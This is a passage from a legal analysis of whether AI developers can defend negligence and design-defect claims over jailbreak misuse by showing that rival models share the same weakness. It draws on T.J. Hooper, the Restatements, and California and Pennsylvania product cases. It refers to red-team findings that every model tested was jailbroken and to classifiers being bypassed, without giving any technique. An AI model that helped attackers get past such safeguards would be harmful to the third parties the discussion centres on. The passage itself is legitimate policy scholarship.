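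Even the *Gates* majority called *Helling* unusual and its rule limited. Both cases involved severe, irreversible harm and a precaution that was simple, cheap and free of risk. Courts in other states have generally not followed *Helling*. The case shows that a court can find a whole profession's practice negligent, but a plaintiff who relies on it needs to identify a precaution almost as easy as the eye test in that case.

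### The rule today

The usual summary of the modern rule is section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published in 2010 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement does not bind courts, but they often adopt its wording. Under section 13, as quoted on the teaching site Open Casebook, compliance with custom is evidence that a person was not negligent "but does not preclude a finding of negligence". Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but does not require a jury to find negligence.

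Custom can count for or against a firm. It deserves some weight because many firms have had to decide whether a precaution was worth the expense, and their choices show what is practical. A precaution that nobody takes may be too expensive or may not work, but a firm that omits one nearly everyone else takes needs to explain why.

Courts accepted that second kind of evidence well before the Restatement. In *Aldrich v. Monroe* (1880), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire said that if a driver knew of the local practice of chaining a loaded wagon's wheels on a certain hill and ignored it, the jury could treat that as evidence of carelessness. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, reprinted by Open Casebook, a tenant was severely cut in 1976 when a bathtub door made of ordinary glass shattered. New York's highest court held that a jury could find the landlord negligent on evidence that landlords commonly used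 safety glass.

Medicine is the main exception. Courts have traditionally let the profession's own practice set the standard for doctors, but this is changing. Under a Restatement completed in 2024, customary practice informs the standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. The legal scholar Richard Epstein examined the wider case for relying on custom and criticised Hand's approach in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992).

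### Applying the rule to "no rival does better"

Under section 13, proof that no rival does better is useful evidence for a developer but not a complete defence. Before giving that evidence any weight, a court should check that the developer has proved a custom. A custom is something firms do, such as testing a model before release or running a classifier on every request, and a weakness to jailbreaks is what remains after they have done it. The UK AI Security Institute broke every model it tried, but that does not establish what precautions developers usually take. The developer needs evidence of its rivals' testing, classifiers, monitoring and repairs, and must show that it did about as much.

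The court must also decide which safeguards count toward the custom, as the two *Hooper* judges did. Suppose that nine out of ten developers run classifiers, but only four of those classifiers cover cyberattacks. If the court counts classifiers of any kind, a developer whose classifier covers only biological weapons could say that it follows the custom, but if the court counts only cyber classifiers, there is no settled custom either way. Whether the safeguard works also matters. The *Hooper* left port with a radio, but it made no difference to the outcome because the set was broken. Similarly, a developer gains little by showing that it has a classifier if attackers can bypass it in minutes with a method already in public use.

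A court that looks at specific precautions may not need the remark about universal disregard. Davies found that some developers' models took far longer to break than others', and attributed the improvement to targeted investment. If so, some developers have taken precautions that others have not, as Hand believed was true of the tugs. A developer with weaker safeguards then cannot claim that everyone behaves alike. Its failure to adopt the stronger safeguards is itself evidence of negligence if they have become usual, and even if they have not, the court can still decide that the more careful developers were right.

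Developers with the strongest safeguards are in a much better position. They can show that they did at least as much as anyone else, and a jury might reasonably conclude that they did enough. A plaintiff would then have to identify a precaution that no developer was taking but a prudent one would have taken. *Helling* shows that this is possible, though it is much harder than pointing to a rival with a better safeguard.

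The comparison must also account for what the developer knew. In *Behymer* an ordinary jolt became potentially negligent because the crew knew about the ice and the man on the roof. Similarly, safeguards that are adequate for most models may be inadequate for one that is much better at finding software flaws. A developer that has received a report of a working jailbreak is also in a different position from rivals that have not. It cannot justify leaving the jailbreak unfixed for months merely by showing that its safeguards matched theirs on the day of release.

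Custom is weaker evidence in a new industry, because firms have had less time to learn which precautions work. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered this problem in an 1848 case about an accident at a railroad crossing. The trial judge had told jurors that ordinary practice would be the test if it had settled what care was reasonable at crossings, but had pointed out that railroads were new. Jailbreak safeguards are newer than railroads were then, and developers change them every few months.

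That speed makes dates important. Hand wrote in 1932 that a suitable radio could "now" be bought cheaply, but the barges had sunk in 1928. The gap probably did not matter, since Coxe had found that radios were already widespread in March 1928. With AI, a gap of four months could matter a great deal. A classifier that a rival introduced in September is poor evidence that a developer was careless in June, unless the method was already available then, but it is better evidence of what the developer should have done by December.

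### What AI scholars take from *Hooper*

Several writers have applied *Hooper* to AI developers. Kierans and colleagues use it to argue that voluntary safety standards can have legal force without a new statute. They reason that because courts ask what was reasonable, a document such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may help define reasonable care even if few companies follow it. This is plausible, though such a standard would be only evidence. The more closely it described a practical precaution, the more it would help a jury.

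*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a developer that follows accepted industry standards could defend itself against a charge of recklessness. Recklessness is easier to rebut than negligence, because a reckless person knowingly ignores a serious risk, whereas someone can be negligent without noticing the risk. The paper adds that emerging standards for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming already create a baseline for other companies. As these standards spread, a company that does not follow them will find it harder to defend itself by citing common practice.

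Mukherjee and Chang (2026) go further in *Operational Agency*, suggesting that an AI developer's position is "arguably weaker" than the tug owner's. The tug owner failed to obtain a source of warnings, whereas a developer may already have warnings in its own safety logs and risk scores and ignore them. This argument is strong when the logs showed the danger that later caused the harm, but weaker when an attacker used a new technique that triggered no alarm or when the useful warning was among thousands of false ones.

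They also argue that failing to test rigorously for jailbreaks would be strong evidence of negligence, as would using easily bypassed safeguards when sturdier ones were feasible. But they cite research in which weaknesses persisted even in models that testers had attacked extensively. A jailbreak that surfaces after release therefore does not prove that the developer failed to look for it. A plaintiff has a much better case against a company that did little testing, or that found a serious weakness and did nothing about it.

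*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a negligence standard, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, that would judge an AI system's performance against both humans and other algorithms. A developer whose model resisted attacks as well as its rivals' models would do well on the comparison with other algorithms. But if that were the only comparison, an industry in which every model was weak would set itself a low standard, which is the result Hand wanted to avoid.

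*Hooper* fits jailbreaks less well than these arguments suggest, because it concerned a cheap device that tug owners could buy. No one sells a jailbreak-proof safeguard, and the measures that do exist can block legitimate work, in addition to their expense. Attackers also look for ways around each new defence, whereas installing radios on ships has no effect on a storm. A plaintiff who argues that a developer should have had perfect jailbreak resistance, as the tugs should have had radios, is asking for something the developer could not have obtained, and courts need other reasoning for risks that no available precaution removes.

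The comparison works better for particular measures. The classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested was very hard to break on questions about weapons, without increasing refusals of ordinary requests. If a rival could have built something similar at reasonable cost, a court could treat its absence much as Hand treated the missing radios. Any serious developer can also test before release and promptly repair reported jailbreaks, and both are worth doing even if they work imperfectly.

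The plaintiff would still have to show that the missing safeguard caused the harm. In *Hooper* this was fairly easy, because the captains of both tugs had admitted that they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard a forecast. A plaintiff suing an AI developer will rarely have similar testimony from the attacker. Logs could show which technique the attacker used, and experts could then test it against the safeguard the developer left out. If the safeguard blocks the attack in repeated tests, the plaintiff has evidence close to the captains' admissions. If the attack still gets through, leaving the safeguard out may have been careless but probably did not cause the harm.

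## When courts defer to common practice, and whether AI developers qualify

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not define it. This rule has serious critics, who argue that courts should often accept what a trade normally does because people in the trade know better than a judge or jury which precautions are worth the expense. Their argument is strong when the people at risk are the trade's own customers, but much weaker for AI misuse, where most victims would be strangers who never dealt with the developer.

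### Why a trade's own practice can be a good guide

Epstein argued that custom is reliable where the parties deal with each other and can bargain over risk. If a radio costs a tug company $100 a voyage and saves the cargo's owner $500 in expected losses, the owner should gladly pay an extra $200 for a tug with a radio, and both sides gain. If cargo owners who know the risks keep choosing tugs without radios, the radios probably aren't worth the money. A court that later calls the tug company careless is overriding a bargain that suited both sides. On this view, *Hooper* was a poor case for distrusting custom, since coal shippers, barge owners and tug owners were all businesses that could allocate the risk by contract.

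Judge Richard Posner gave an economic version of the argument in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine*, a 1993 decision of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit about a barge that came loose from its dock. He reasoned that the weight custom deserves depends on who is likely to get hurt. If an industry's potential victims are its customers, competition pushes firms to take the precautions those customers would pay for, so a firm that follows custom has probably taken enough care. If the potential victims are strangers, tort law has to create that pressure because the market doesn't.

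Deferring to custom also makes the law more predictable. Solomon (2014), in *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice*, points out that juries decide one case at a time, without giving reasons or setting precedents, so a firm may struggle to know in advance what will count as wrongdoing. Solomon proposes that judges and juries presumptively defer to outside signs of what society accepts, such as statutes, custom and the market. Under that rule, an AI developer could check before release whether its testing matched the usual practice. If it did, the developer would start any later lawsuit with an advantage, though it could still lose.

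### When the victim is a stranger

Suppose a stricter classifier would cost a developer $2 million a year in engineering and lost customers. It would prevent $10 million a year in expected harm, of which $9.5 million would fall on people with no connection to the developer. Customers who care only about their own losses would pay at most $500,000 a year for it, so a developer that adopted it would lose at least $1.5 million a year. Under the Hand formula, every developer that leaves it out is negligent, yet competition may keep any of them from adopting it. A court could learn from that custom what customers want, but almost nothing about what a developer owes to strangers.

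The interests of the two groups can conflict directly. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of training a model so that bad actors can't use it to cause a pandemic, which would also make it less useful for legitimate biological research. It compares this with car design, in which companies have often put passengers' safety well ahead of pedestrians'.

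Many customers are also potential victims. A bank that uses an AI model may fear that criminals will use one to attack it. Choosing a supplier with strong safeguards won't protect the bank, because the criminal will be using a different account and perhaps a different supplier. If the bank pays extra for a safer model, nearly all the benefit goes to others, so even well-informed customers will tend to pay too little for safety.

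Developers have reasons to invest in safeguards besides fear of lawsuits, including their reputations, pressure from governments and their employees' convictions. But if courts treated following common practice as conclusive proof of reasonable care, they would remove much of the incentive that lawsuits provide, because a firm would gain no legal protection by doing more than its rivals.

Strangers can also benefit from a model that refuses less. If security researchers use it to find and repair flaws in common software, everyone who runs that software is safer, and the developer collects only a small part of the value. Ramakrishnan relies heavily on such benefits in arguing against strict liability. Because of them, common practice could be too cautious as well as too lax. In either case, the market price of safety doesn't reflect the effects on most of the people involved, so a court has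 to consider them itself.

The argument from predictability applies regardless of who the victim is, but only if a practice is settled enough for firms to follow and courts to identify.

### The medical exception

Courts have let custom decide mainly in medicine. The argument from bargaining partly fits that field, because patients choose their doctors and usually pay them, directly or through an insurer. Jurors also lack the training to judge a difficult operation for themselves.

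A further reason, according to Choi (2024) in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, is that experts in fields such as medicine and law often disagree about the best practice. If one group of surgeons would operate at once and another would wait, a jury has no good way to choose between them. Under the customary standard, a doctor may therefore follow an established minority tradition, even if most other doctors would strongly object.

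Courts have been moving away from this deference for decades. *Helling v. Carey*, the Washington glaucoma case, was an early and unusually bold departure. In *The Quiet Demise of Deference to Custom*, the legal scholar Philip Peters counted a dozen states that had expressly refused to be bound by medical custom by 2000. The 2024 Restatement takes the same view. The practical change is smaller, because a patient normally still needs a medical expert to testify that the doctor fell short of the standard of care, and experts tend to describe what competent doctors do.

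An AI developer that wanted the traditional medical rule would therefore be asking courts to extend a rule that they are moving away from even for doctors. The developer would also need a broader version of the rule than most doctors had, because it mainly governed claims by patients, who had a relationship with the doctor. The victim of a cyberattack has no such relationship with the company whose model the attacker used.

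### Treating AI developers as professionals

Choi nonetheless thinks customary care arguably fits AI better than a single standard of reasonableness. Practices are changing quickly, and AI companies build such different systems for such different uses that one standard might be too hard to work out. A customary standard would give competing approaches room to develop.

Choi does not intend this as an exemption from liability. Experts would have to testify about what the industry actually does, which would make its practices public. A court could also condemn obviously unacceptable conduct without expert testimony. To help courts identify such conduct, Choi suggests listing the worst AI development practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and the nonprofit Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity.

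The proposal would still greatly strengthen the shared-weakness defence. Choi says that even the ordinary standard doesn't require a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. Under a customary standard, the whole industry could take too few precautions, and each firm would still count as having taken due care unless its conduct was plainly indefensible.

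A developer whose safeguards were weaker than its rivals' might claim to follow a minority school of thought. For example, a company that publishes its models' weights could argue that openness allows independent safety research and that whoever runs a model should be responsible for safeguards. People can reasonably disagree about that. But a company that ran the same kind of service as its rivals and simply spent less on classifiers would have no such school to cite, and a court should not invent one for it.

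Choi's case also contains a tension. Customary care suits fields whose members disagree, yet Choi sees reasons to expect AI developers to converge on common standards, because they form a small community and use similar techniques. If they do converge, a court can judge whether the agreed methods were reasonable, and the main reason for special treatment disappears.

### What the case for ordinary negligence implies

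Most scholars of AI liability have wanted to replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, mainly because the duty of reasonable care is flexible enough to cover the many ways a developer can cause harm. These include letting thieves steal a model, using a dangerous one carelessly inside the company and failing to monitor customers. Several of the article's arguments are relevant to how much weight custom deserves.

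One argument supports giving industry custom some weight. Under negligence, a company's lawyer can tell its leaders that meeting or exceeding best practices for testing and safeguards will offer some protection against a ruinous judgment. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't say this. If courts ignored custom entirely, the lawyer would have a weaker argument for following good practices, though not for taking precautions that are plainly worthwhile.

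When custom is the only benchmark, the test can become circular. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same AI model to diagnose an illness, and a court judges the model by comparing its error rate with theirs. The model will always pass, because the doctors' errors are largely its own. Ramakrishnan uses this example against proposals, such as Diamantis's, to judge the "negligence" of AI models themselves, but a court that relied only on custom to judge developers would likewise excuse any weakness they all share.

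Even choosing the comparison group is difficult. It could include models with the same architecture, computing power or uses, and Ramakrishnan finds no principled way to decide. A developer would propose the group that made its own safeguards look best.

An industry's habits also differ from norms the public has accepted. Drivers may take a longer, prettier route even though this puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk, and few judges would let a jury call that negligent. Ramakrishnan argues that no similar norm allows a company to release a potentially dangerous AI system merely because its harmful behaviour is hard to predict or prevent. Most people drive or live among drivers and have had a century to decide what risks they will tolerate, but a handful of companies can establish a practice before most people have heard of it.

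Ramakrishnan also suggests a rule that would let legislatures use industry practice against a developer. A developer would face extra penalties if it wrongfully caused a catastrophe after leaving out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, provided that the omission was plausibly a cause. Its directors and officers could be personally liable. The penalties could apply even if most of the developer's rivals shared the weakness. The rule would not cover a precaution that every developer had neglected, so a court would still need its ordinary power to find a whole industry careless.

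### Whether developers have settled practices

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, lack most of the features that persuaded courts to trust doctors. Engineers don't need a licence to work on a model's safeguards, and no professional body can bar them from the work if they do it badly.

The small number of companies is also a problem for deference. Ramakrishnan describes a field dominated by a handful, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Five companies that hire from one another and study one another's releases provide far fewer independent judgments than the many firms in an ordinary trade. If three of them skip a precaution, two may simply have copied the third. However, the small number makes it easier to find out what each company does.

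Many medical practices also stay in use long enough for doctors to see how their patients fare. By the time a lawsuit over the Fable 5 episode came to trial, both the original classifier and its replacement would probably be obsolete.

The companies also write many of the standards themselves, for example through the Frontier Model Forum. Official guidance is more independent but often too vague to decide a case. Choi points out that NIST's risk management framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment", and that NIST acknowledges a lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure risk.

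A plaintiff might struggle to find an expert witness to challenge the companies' account of their own practices. According to Ramakrishnan, former employees of the leading companies founded and largely staff many of the independent organisations that test models. Some may still hold shares in those companies, and the organisations depend on the companies' cooperation for access. Choi hopes that expert testimony would reveal industry practice, but this is less likely where the only available experts have reason to favour the companies.

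Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage companies from investigating risks, because whatever they find may later help a plaintiff. A customary standard could make this worse. If no company looked for a certain weakness, not looking would be the custom, and each company could defend itself by showing that the others hadn't looked either.

Developers may still have some customs worth considering. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is probably now an established practice among the leading companies, but that doesn't show that they agree on how quickly to fix a reported jailbreak.

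### Turning a private standard into a legal shield

Legislatures could remove the need to identify an industry custom by letting an approved body write the standard and protecting any developer that met it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. A government commission would license private certifiers, which would set technical standards for safety and security. Participation would be voluntary, and a certifier would audit each participating developer every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew the protection because the developer broke the rules.

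Ball compares AI with electricity and telephone networks. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because people use telephones for almost everything and the company can't be responsible for all of it. Ball also fears that judges and juries with no special expertise will otherwise set the first real safety standards for AI, in whichever cases happen to reach them. The comparison with telephones is limited because a model capable of aiding misuse might give an attacker skills they lack, which a phone company doesn't do for a fraudster.

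The plan would protect developers much more than the medical rule protects doctors. A victim could no longer win by proving ordinary negligence, even if a rival had cheaply fixed the same weakness months earlier. The fact that other developers shared the weakness would matter mainly as evidence that the developer was not grossly negligent.

The obvious objection to Ball's plan is that the industry could set the standard that excuses it. Developers would choose their certifiers, and a lenient one would attract business. If a certifier required only what its clients already did, it would approve any weakness they shared. Ball accepts that some of the certifiers' expertise would probably come from the AI industry, from people who might still have a financial interest in it. One of the plan's main inspirations is a paper that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote with the scholar Gillian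 Hadfield, and Ball discloses that Anthropic would be among the companies covered.

Ball replies that the government can supervise the certifiers. It could require their staff to sell shares in AI companies, keep recent industry employees off their boards and limit the proportion of staff from the industry. The commission could also revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. If two companies use the same lax certifier and one company's model causes a disaster, the other could lose its immunity as well, so both have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

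This is a real deterrent, but it works better against a certifier that ignores its own rules than against one that enforces weak rules. Ball wants the commission to review applications mainly for technical competence and to have no broad power to make rules, so it might have little ground for rejecting a standard as too low. The threat would also be less credible if most leading developers used the same certifier, since revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to liability at once. Unless revocation applied to harm that had already happened, victims of the disaster that revealed the certifier's failings still couldn't sue for ordinary negligence.

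A weaker shield would avoid some of these problems. Ball suggests full immunity could stop at a fixed level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, certification might create only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, or give no protection at all. A presumption could also replace immunity in every case, though Ball expects some companies would then decline to join. Like Solomon's approach to custom, a presumption would give developers some predictability while still letting courts find that a standard was too low.

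Ramakrishnan also wants outside experts to check developers before harm occurs, but would make oversight a legal requirement instead of offering immunity in return. Another proposal in the article is for legislatures to impose extra damages on a developer that wrongfully injures someone without having employed independent investigators. This would encourage outside scrutiny without taking away the victim's claim.

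### Questions to ask before giving custom weight

A judge should first ask who bears the risk. If a hospital negotiates the settings of a model it buys and then loses its own data, the usual terms of such deals are good evidence of what both sides thought was worth paying for. Those terms deserve little weight if a criminal uses the model to attack a different hospital, which had no part in the deal.

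A standard also has more authority if people with different interests helped write it, including outside testers and people an attack would hurt. A judge can ask whether the companies could veto its contents, who paid for the work, and whether any company had to change its practices to comply. If none did, the standard may only describe what the companies were already doing.

Finally, the judge should find out whether developers chose the practice for safety or fell into it by default. Internal records may show that a developer tested a stricter classifier, measured how many attacks it stopped and how many honest requests it blocked, and rejected it for reasons that still look sensible. If several developers separately did the same, their agreement is strong evidence that the classifier's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Agreement among developers who never tried one provides almost no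 evidence of whether it would have worked.

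## Design defects: what rivals' identical designs prove

A plaintiff who can't show that a developer was careless may still win by showing that its model was defectively designed. In a negligence case, jurors judge how the company behaved, and its rivals' behaviour is a natural comparison. Under strict liability they judge the product, so rivals' designs matter only as evidence about the product itself, such as whether anyone could have made a safer version at a tolerable price. Pennsylvania doesn't let jurors hear that rivals used the same design. Most US states do, though jurors can still find the product defective.

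### California's two tests

In August 1970, Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a very large forklift, on a building site in Santa Cruz. He was lifting lumber on a steep slope when the load seemed to tip. Coworkers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. Barker argued that the loader should have had outriggers (arms that reach the ground to steady it), a roll bar, seat belts and a "park" position on its transmission.

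The manufacturer replied in part with a shared-weakness defence. Its expert testified that no competing loader with a similar lifting height had outriggers, although one competitor offered them as an option on a taller model. The company also said that nobody made a transmission with a park position for this type of vehicle. The jury found for the manufacturer.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), California's highest court reversed the verdict because the trial judge had told jurors that the loader had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use" to be defective. Justice Tobriner's opinion gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, California's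 version of the risk-utility test, a design that meets those expectations is still defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors can consider how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had.

Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Tobriner put this burden on the manufacturer because it knows most about the feasibility and cost of alternatives. The same is true of an AI developer, which holds the records of its own jailbreak tests and knows how many legitimate requests a stricter classifier would have refused.

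Tobriner was also wary of letting familiarity excuse a dangerous design. A manufacturer could often argue that its product met consumers' expectations because they already knew identical items from the same product line. In an earlier California case, the court held that a power lawn mower could be defective even though any buyer could see its unguarded hole. Publicity about jailbreaks might likewise lower people's expectations of AI models, but it would not protect a developer under the risk-benefit test.

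The two tests suit different products. In January 1984 a Datsun skidded into Terri Soule's Camaro, and both her ankles were fractured. The Camaro's left front wheel had broken loose and collapsed backwards. Soule said the wheel had crushed the floor of the car into her feet. General Motors blamed the force of the collision, and experts on both sides argued about metal, bones and crash tests. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (Baxter, 1994), the California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have given jurors the consumer-expectations test in so complex a case, but it upheld her $1.65 million award because the error had made no difference. *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999) quotes the rule that this test is for cases in which users' "everyday experience" permits a conclusion that the design violated minimum safety assumptions.

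Baxter contrasted *Soule* with the case of a bus passenger who was thrown from her seat during a sharp turn and had no grab bar within reach. Jurors ride buses, so photographs of the interior were enough for them to decide what safety a passenger expects. The general public's expectations count, not those of the industry or a government agency.

Most jailbreak cases would resemble the Camaro case more than the bus case, because ordinary people have no experience from which to judge how many hours a classifier should withstand a skilled attacker. But they might have a firm view about a model that gave dangerous instructions to anyone who asked twice, and the consumer-expectations test could apply in that case. A developer could not defeat a claim under that test merely by showing that other companies expected no better.

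Rivals' designs also came up in *Soule*. The plaintiff's experts pointed to the Ford Mustang, whose frame limited how far back a loose wheel could travel. General Motors answered that the Mustang's design did not suit the Camaro and was not clearly safer in every kind of crash, and that a newer Ford had adopted the Camaro's design. Both sides used Ford's cars as evidence about engineering, which is more informative than counting how many companies use each design.

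### When the plaintiff must supply the safer design

The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* places more of the burden on the injured person. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Besides showing that a model gave an attacker dangerous help, the plaintiff therefore needs to identify an alternative, such as a feasible classifier that would have stopped the request.

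An industry-wide weakness makes a design defect harder to prove, because the plaintiff has no rival's safer product to point to. Comment d, part of the Restatement's official commentary, notes that when the defendant's design was the safest in use at the time of sale, the plaintiff may struggle to prove that anyone could have adopted a better one. The defendant may therefore introduce evidence of industry practice, though it is "not necessarily dispositive". Under the same comment, a jury may still find a defect if expert testimony shows that a better design was practicable, even if no manufacturer had adopted it.

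Comment d most helps the developer with the best safeguards on the market, because that developer can argue that its design was the safest in use. If a company's model failed much sooner than a rival's in comparable tests, the plaintiff can base a case on the rival's safeguard as a working example of a safer design, even though both models eventually failed.

### Pennsylvania keeps the comparison out

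In 1890 Pennsylvania's highest court called ordinary usage the "unbending test" of negligence. The same court now bars manufacturers from telling jurors about ordinary usage in strict-liability design cases.

The rule comes from *Lewis v. Coffing Hoist Div., Duff-Norton* (1987). Eugene Lewis was using an electric chain hoist to lift a heavy metal assembly when a chain stuck. He stumbled, his thumb hit the "down" button on the hand-held control box, and the load swung into his legs. He claimed the buttons needed a guard. The manufacturer wanted its expert to testify that at least 90% of electric hoists made in the United States had no such guard, but the trial judge did not allow it. The jury awarded Lewis $51,692.80 and his wife $5,000.

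Chief Justice Nix, writing for the majority, upheld the ruling. Pennsylvania follows section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a seller can be liable even after taking "all possible care". The majority thought that evidence of industry practice would show only whether the manufacturer had chosen reasonably, and would distract jurors from the control box. A concurring judge wrote that a manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that "the other guys do it too".

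The exclusion affected the two sides unevenly. Lewis's expert could show jurors photographs of another company's control box with protective flanges around the buttons, but the manufacturer could not respond that the same company also sold a box without any guard. That response would have been useful because jurors who see one safer product may assume its maker considered the feature essential.

Justice Flaherty dissented and would have admitted the 90% figure as evidence that people who use hoists regard the design as safe. Flaherty conceded that the figure proved little by itself and would carry more weight alongside a low accident rate. This is a sensible way to judge hoists, since one that thousands of workers use without injury has a safety record. It works poorly for jailbreaks, because wide use of a model by honest customers is weak evidence of how it behaves under attack.

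The court returned to the issue after Michael Sullivan fell through a mobile scaffold. Two spring-loaded pins held its platform in place, and Sullivan argued that a worker could knock them out of position without noticing. The trial judge barred the defendants' expert from testifying that most manufacturers chose this kind of pin and that the scaffold met federal workplace rules and a voluntary national standard. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether the federal safety agency inspects every product and asked to examine a scaffold. Before they saw it, the defence lawyer covered its certification labels with exhibit stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

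The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the award in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*. In the lead opinion, Mundy (2023) reasoned that compliance with a standard proves no characteristic of a product, only how the manufacturer behaved or that some organisation would approve. However, evidence about the features that make a product compliant is presumably still admissible. In Pennsylvania, a developer might therefore be unable to tell jurors that its classifier met an industry standard, but could describe how the classifier works, what it blocks and what honest users would lose with a stricter one.

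Only two of the other five justices joined that opinion. Donohue (2023), in *Sullivan, M., et ux. v. Werner Co., Aplts*, cast the fourth vote for the result on the narrower ground that the defendants had never shown the trial judge the standards themselves. Donohue agreed that following others in the industry is irrelevant, so four of the six justices held that view. But Donohue left open whether a written standard might prove more.

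Donohue used the history of one American ladder standard to explain what a court would need to know. A trade body of ladder makers and suppliers paid for the standard. No interest group could hold more than a third of the seats on the drafting committee. Manufacturers test their own ladders, and the standard is based on designs already in use. Donohue asked whether a standard developed this way is any more than a stamp of approval on existing custom. Courts could ask the same about safety standards that AI companies write for themselves.

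### California admits it for a limited purpose

In April 2010 William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra on a wet mountain road, went over the edge and became quadriplegic. He argued that the pickup should have come with vehicle stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Toyota sold it only as an option, and no competitor offered it on a 2005 pickup at all. An expert for Kim estimated that it would add $300 to $350 to the cost of each truck.

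The jury heard evidence about competitors' designs and found for Toyota. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018), the California Supreme Court upheld that verdict and explained when such evidence is proper. A manufacturer may not use the evidence to argue that it behaved reasonably and therefore owes nothing, because a product can have the same safety features as competing products and still be defective. But the evidence may help jurors judge the design itself. If several companies each studied a feature and decided against it, their decisions may reflect knowledge about how to balance safety, cost and usefulness.

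Under Kruger, whoever offers the evidence must first connect it to causation or to one of the risk-benefit factors. The trial judge considers whether other manufacturers' choices plausibly rest on legitimate, independent research and experience. Even then, the judge may exclude the evidence if it is more likely to mislead than to inform. If the other side asks in time, the judge must tell jurors how they may and may not use the evidence.

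Toyota's closing argument shows why that instruction matters. Its lawyer told jurors that if every 2005 pickup without stability control was defective, there were "a lot of ticking time bombs out there". The intermediate appeals court called this a prime example of irrelevant evidence, since all manufacturers may be producing an unsafe product. Kruger thought that went slightly too far, because the companies' choices might still be evidence of the trade-offs. But the lower court was more nearly right about the argument Toyota actually made, because the number of trucks that would be defective has no bearing on whether $350 of equipment would have been worth having.

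Suppose a serious loss-of-control crash does $1 million of harm on average. At $350 a truck, stability control pays for itself if it prevents at least one such crash for about every 2,850 trucks. That calculation doesn't depend on what other companies sell. Their choices are useful only as evidence of what jurors don't otherwise know, such as how often the system works or whether it creates new dangers.

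Other evidence at the trial suggested that competitors' choices were a poor guide to whether the design was safe. A Toyota manager testified that an engineer had recommended making the system standard on the Tundra, and that market research had found pickup buyers sensitive to price and uninterested in the feature. Toyota had already made it standard on some sport-utility vehicles. Kim's own lawyers had introduced the evidence about competitors, to argue that Toyota left the system out because it saw no competitive advantage in including it. A shared design may therefore help the plaintiff if it shows that companies were focused on each other's prices instead of the danger.

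Two of the seven judges agreed with the result but thought the majority would admit too much of this evidence. Justice Dato compared it to telling jurors that a product had won a consumer award without explaining the criteria. In Dato's view, a defendant whose competitors did careful research should present that research. Dato also saw good reason to treat plaintiffs and defendants differently. A plaintiff can prove that a safety feature is feasible by showing that a rival's product has it, but the feature's absence from every product cannot prove that the defendant's design is safe.

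Dato's objection is especially strong for AI. Some developers, including Anthropic, have published measurements of how many attacks a classifier stops and how many ordinary requests it refuses. Jurors who can see such figures learn little more from hearing that three rivals chose differently. If rivals keep their research secret, a judge may be unable to tell whether their choices pass Kruger's test.

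### Most states treat it as ordinary evidence

Kruger described California as joining a majority of states that admit evidence of industry practice but do not treat it as decisive. Judges in those states generally apply the usual rules of relevance and let jurors decide how much weight the evidence deserves.

Counts of that majority differ. Todd (2023), dissenting from the Pennsylvania decision in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, cited figures from a brief supporting the manufacturer: 46 states admit compliance with voluntary industry standards, and only Montana shares Pennsylvania's exclusion. Sullivan's lawyers counted only the highest state courts and said that 14 admit such evidence under certain circumstances. Both counts concern written standards, which a court may accept more readily than mere proof that everyone does the same thing.

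Todd gave two main reasons for admitting the evidence. First, widespread adoption of a feature, or compliance with a standard, can help jurors judge what was technically feasible and what it cost. Second, it is unfair to let a plaintiff show that a product fell below industry standards while forbidding the manufacturer to show that it met them. The fairness argument is weaker than it sounds because, as Dato noted, rivals' adoption of a feature proves more than their failure to adopt it. Todd's argument about confusion is stronger. The jurors in the scaffold case wondered about federal inspections even though the evidence was excluded, and a judge who had admitted it could have explained what it meant.

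The choice of state could matter a good deal to an AI developer. In a typical state, its lawyers could tell jurors that testers had broken every leading model, and the plaintiff could reply that some models took much longer to break than others. Jurors seem more likely to reach an accurate verdict if they hear both facts than if they hear neither. In Pennsylvania, they might hear neither unless the plaintiff chose to present a rival's stronger safeguard as a feasible alternative.

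### A table saw that no major rival had made safer

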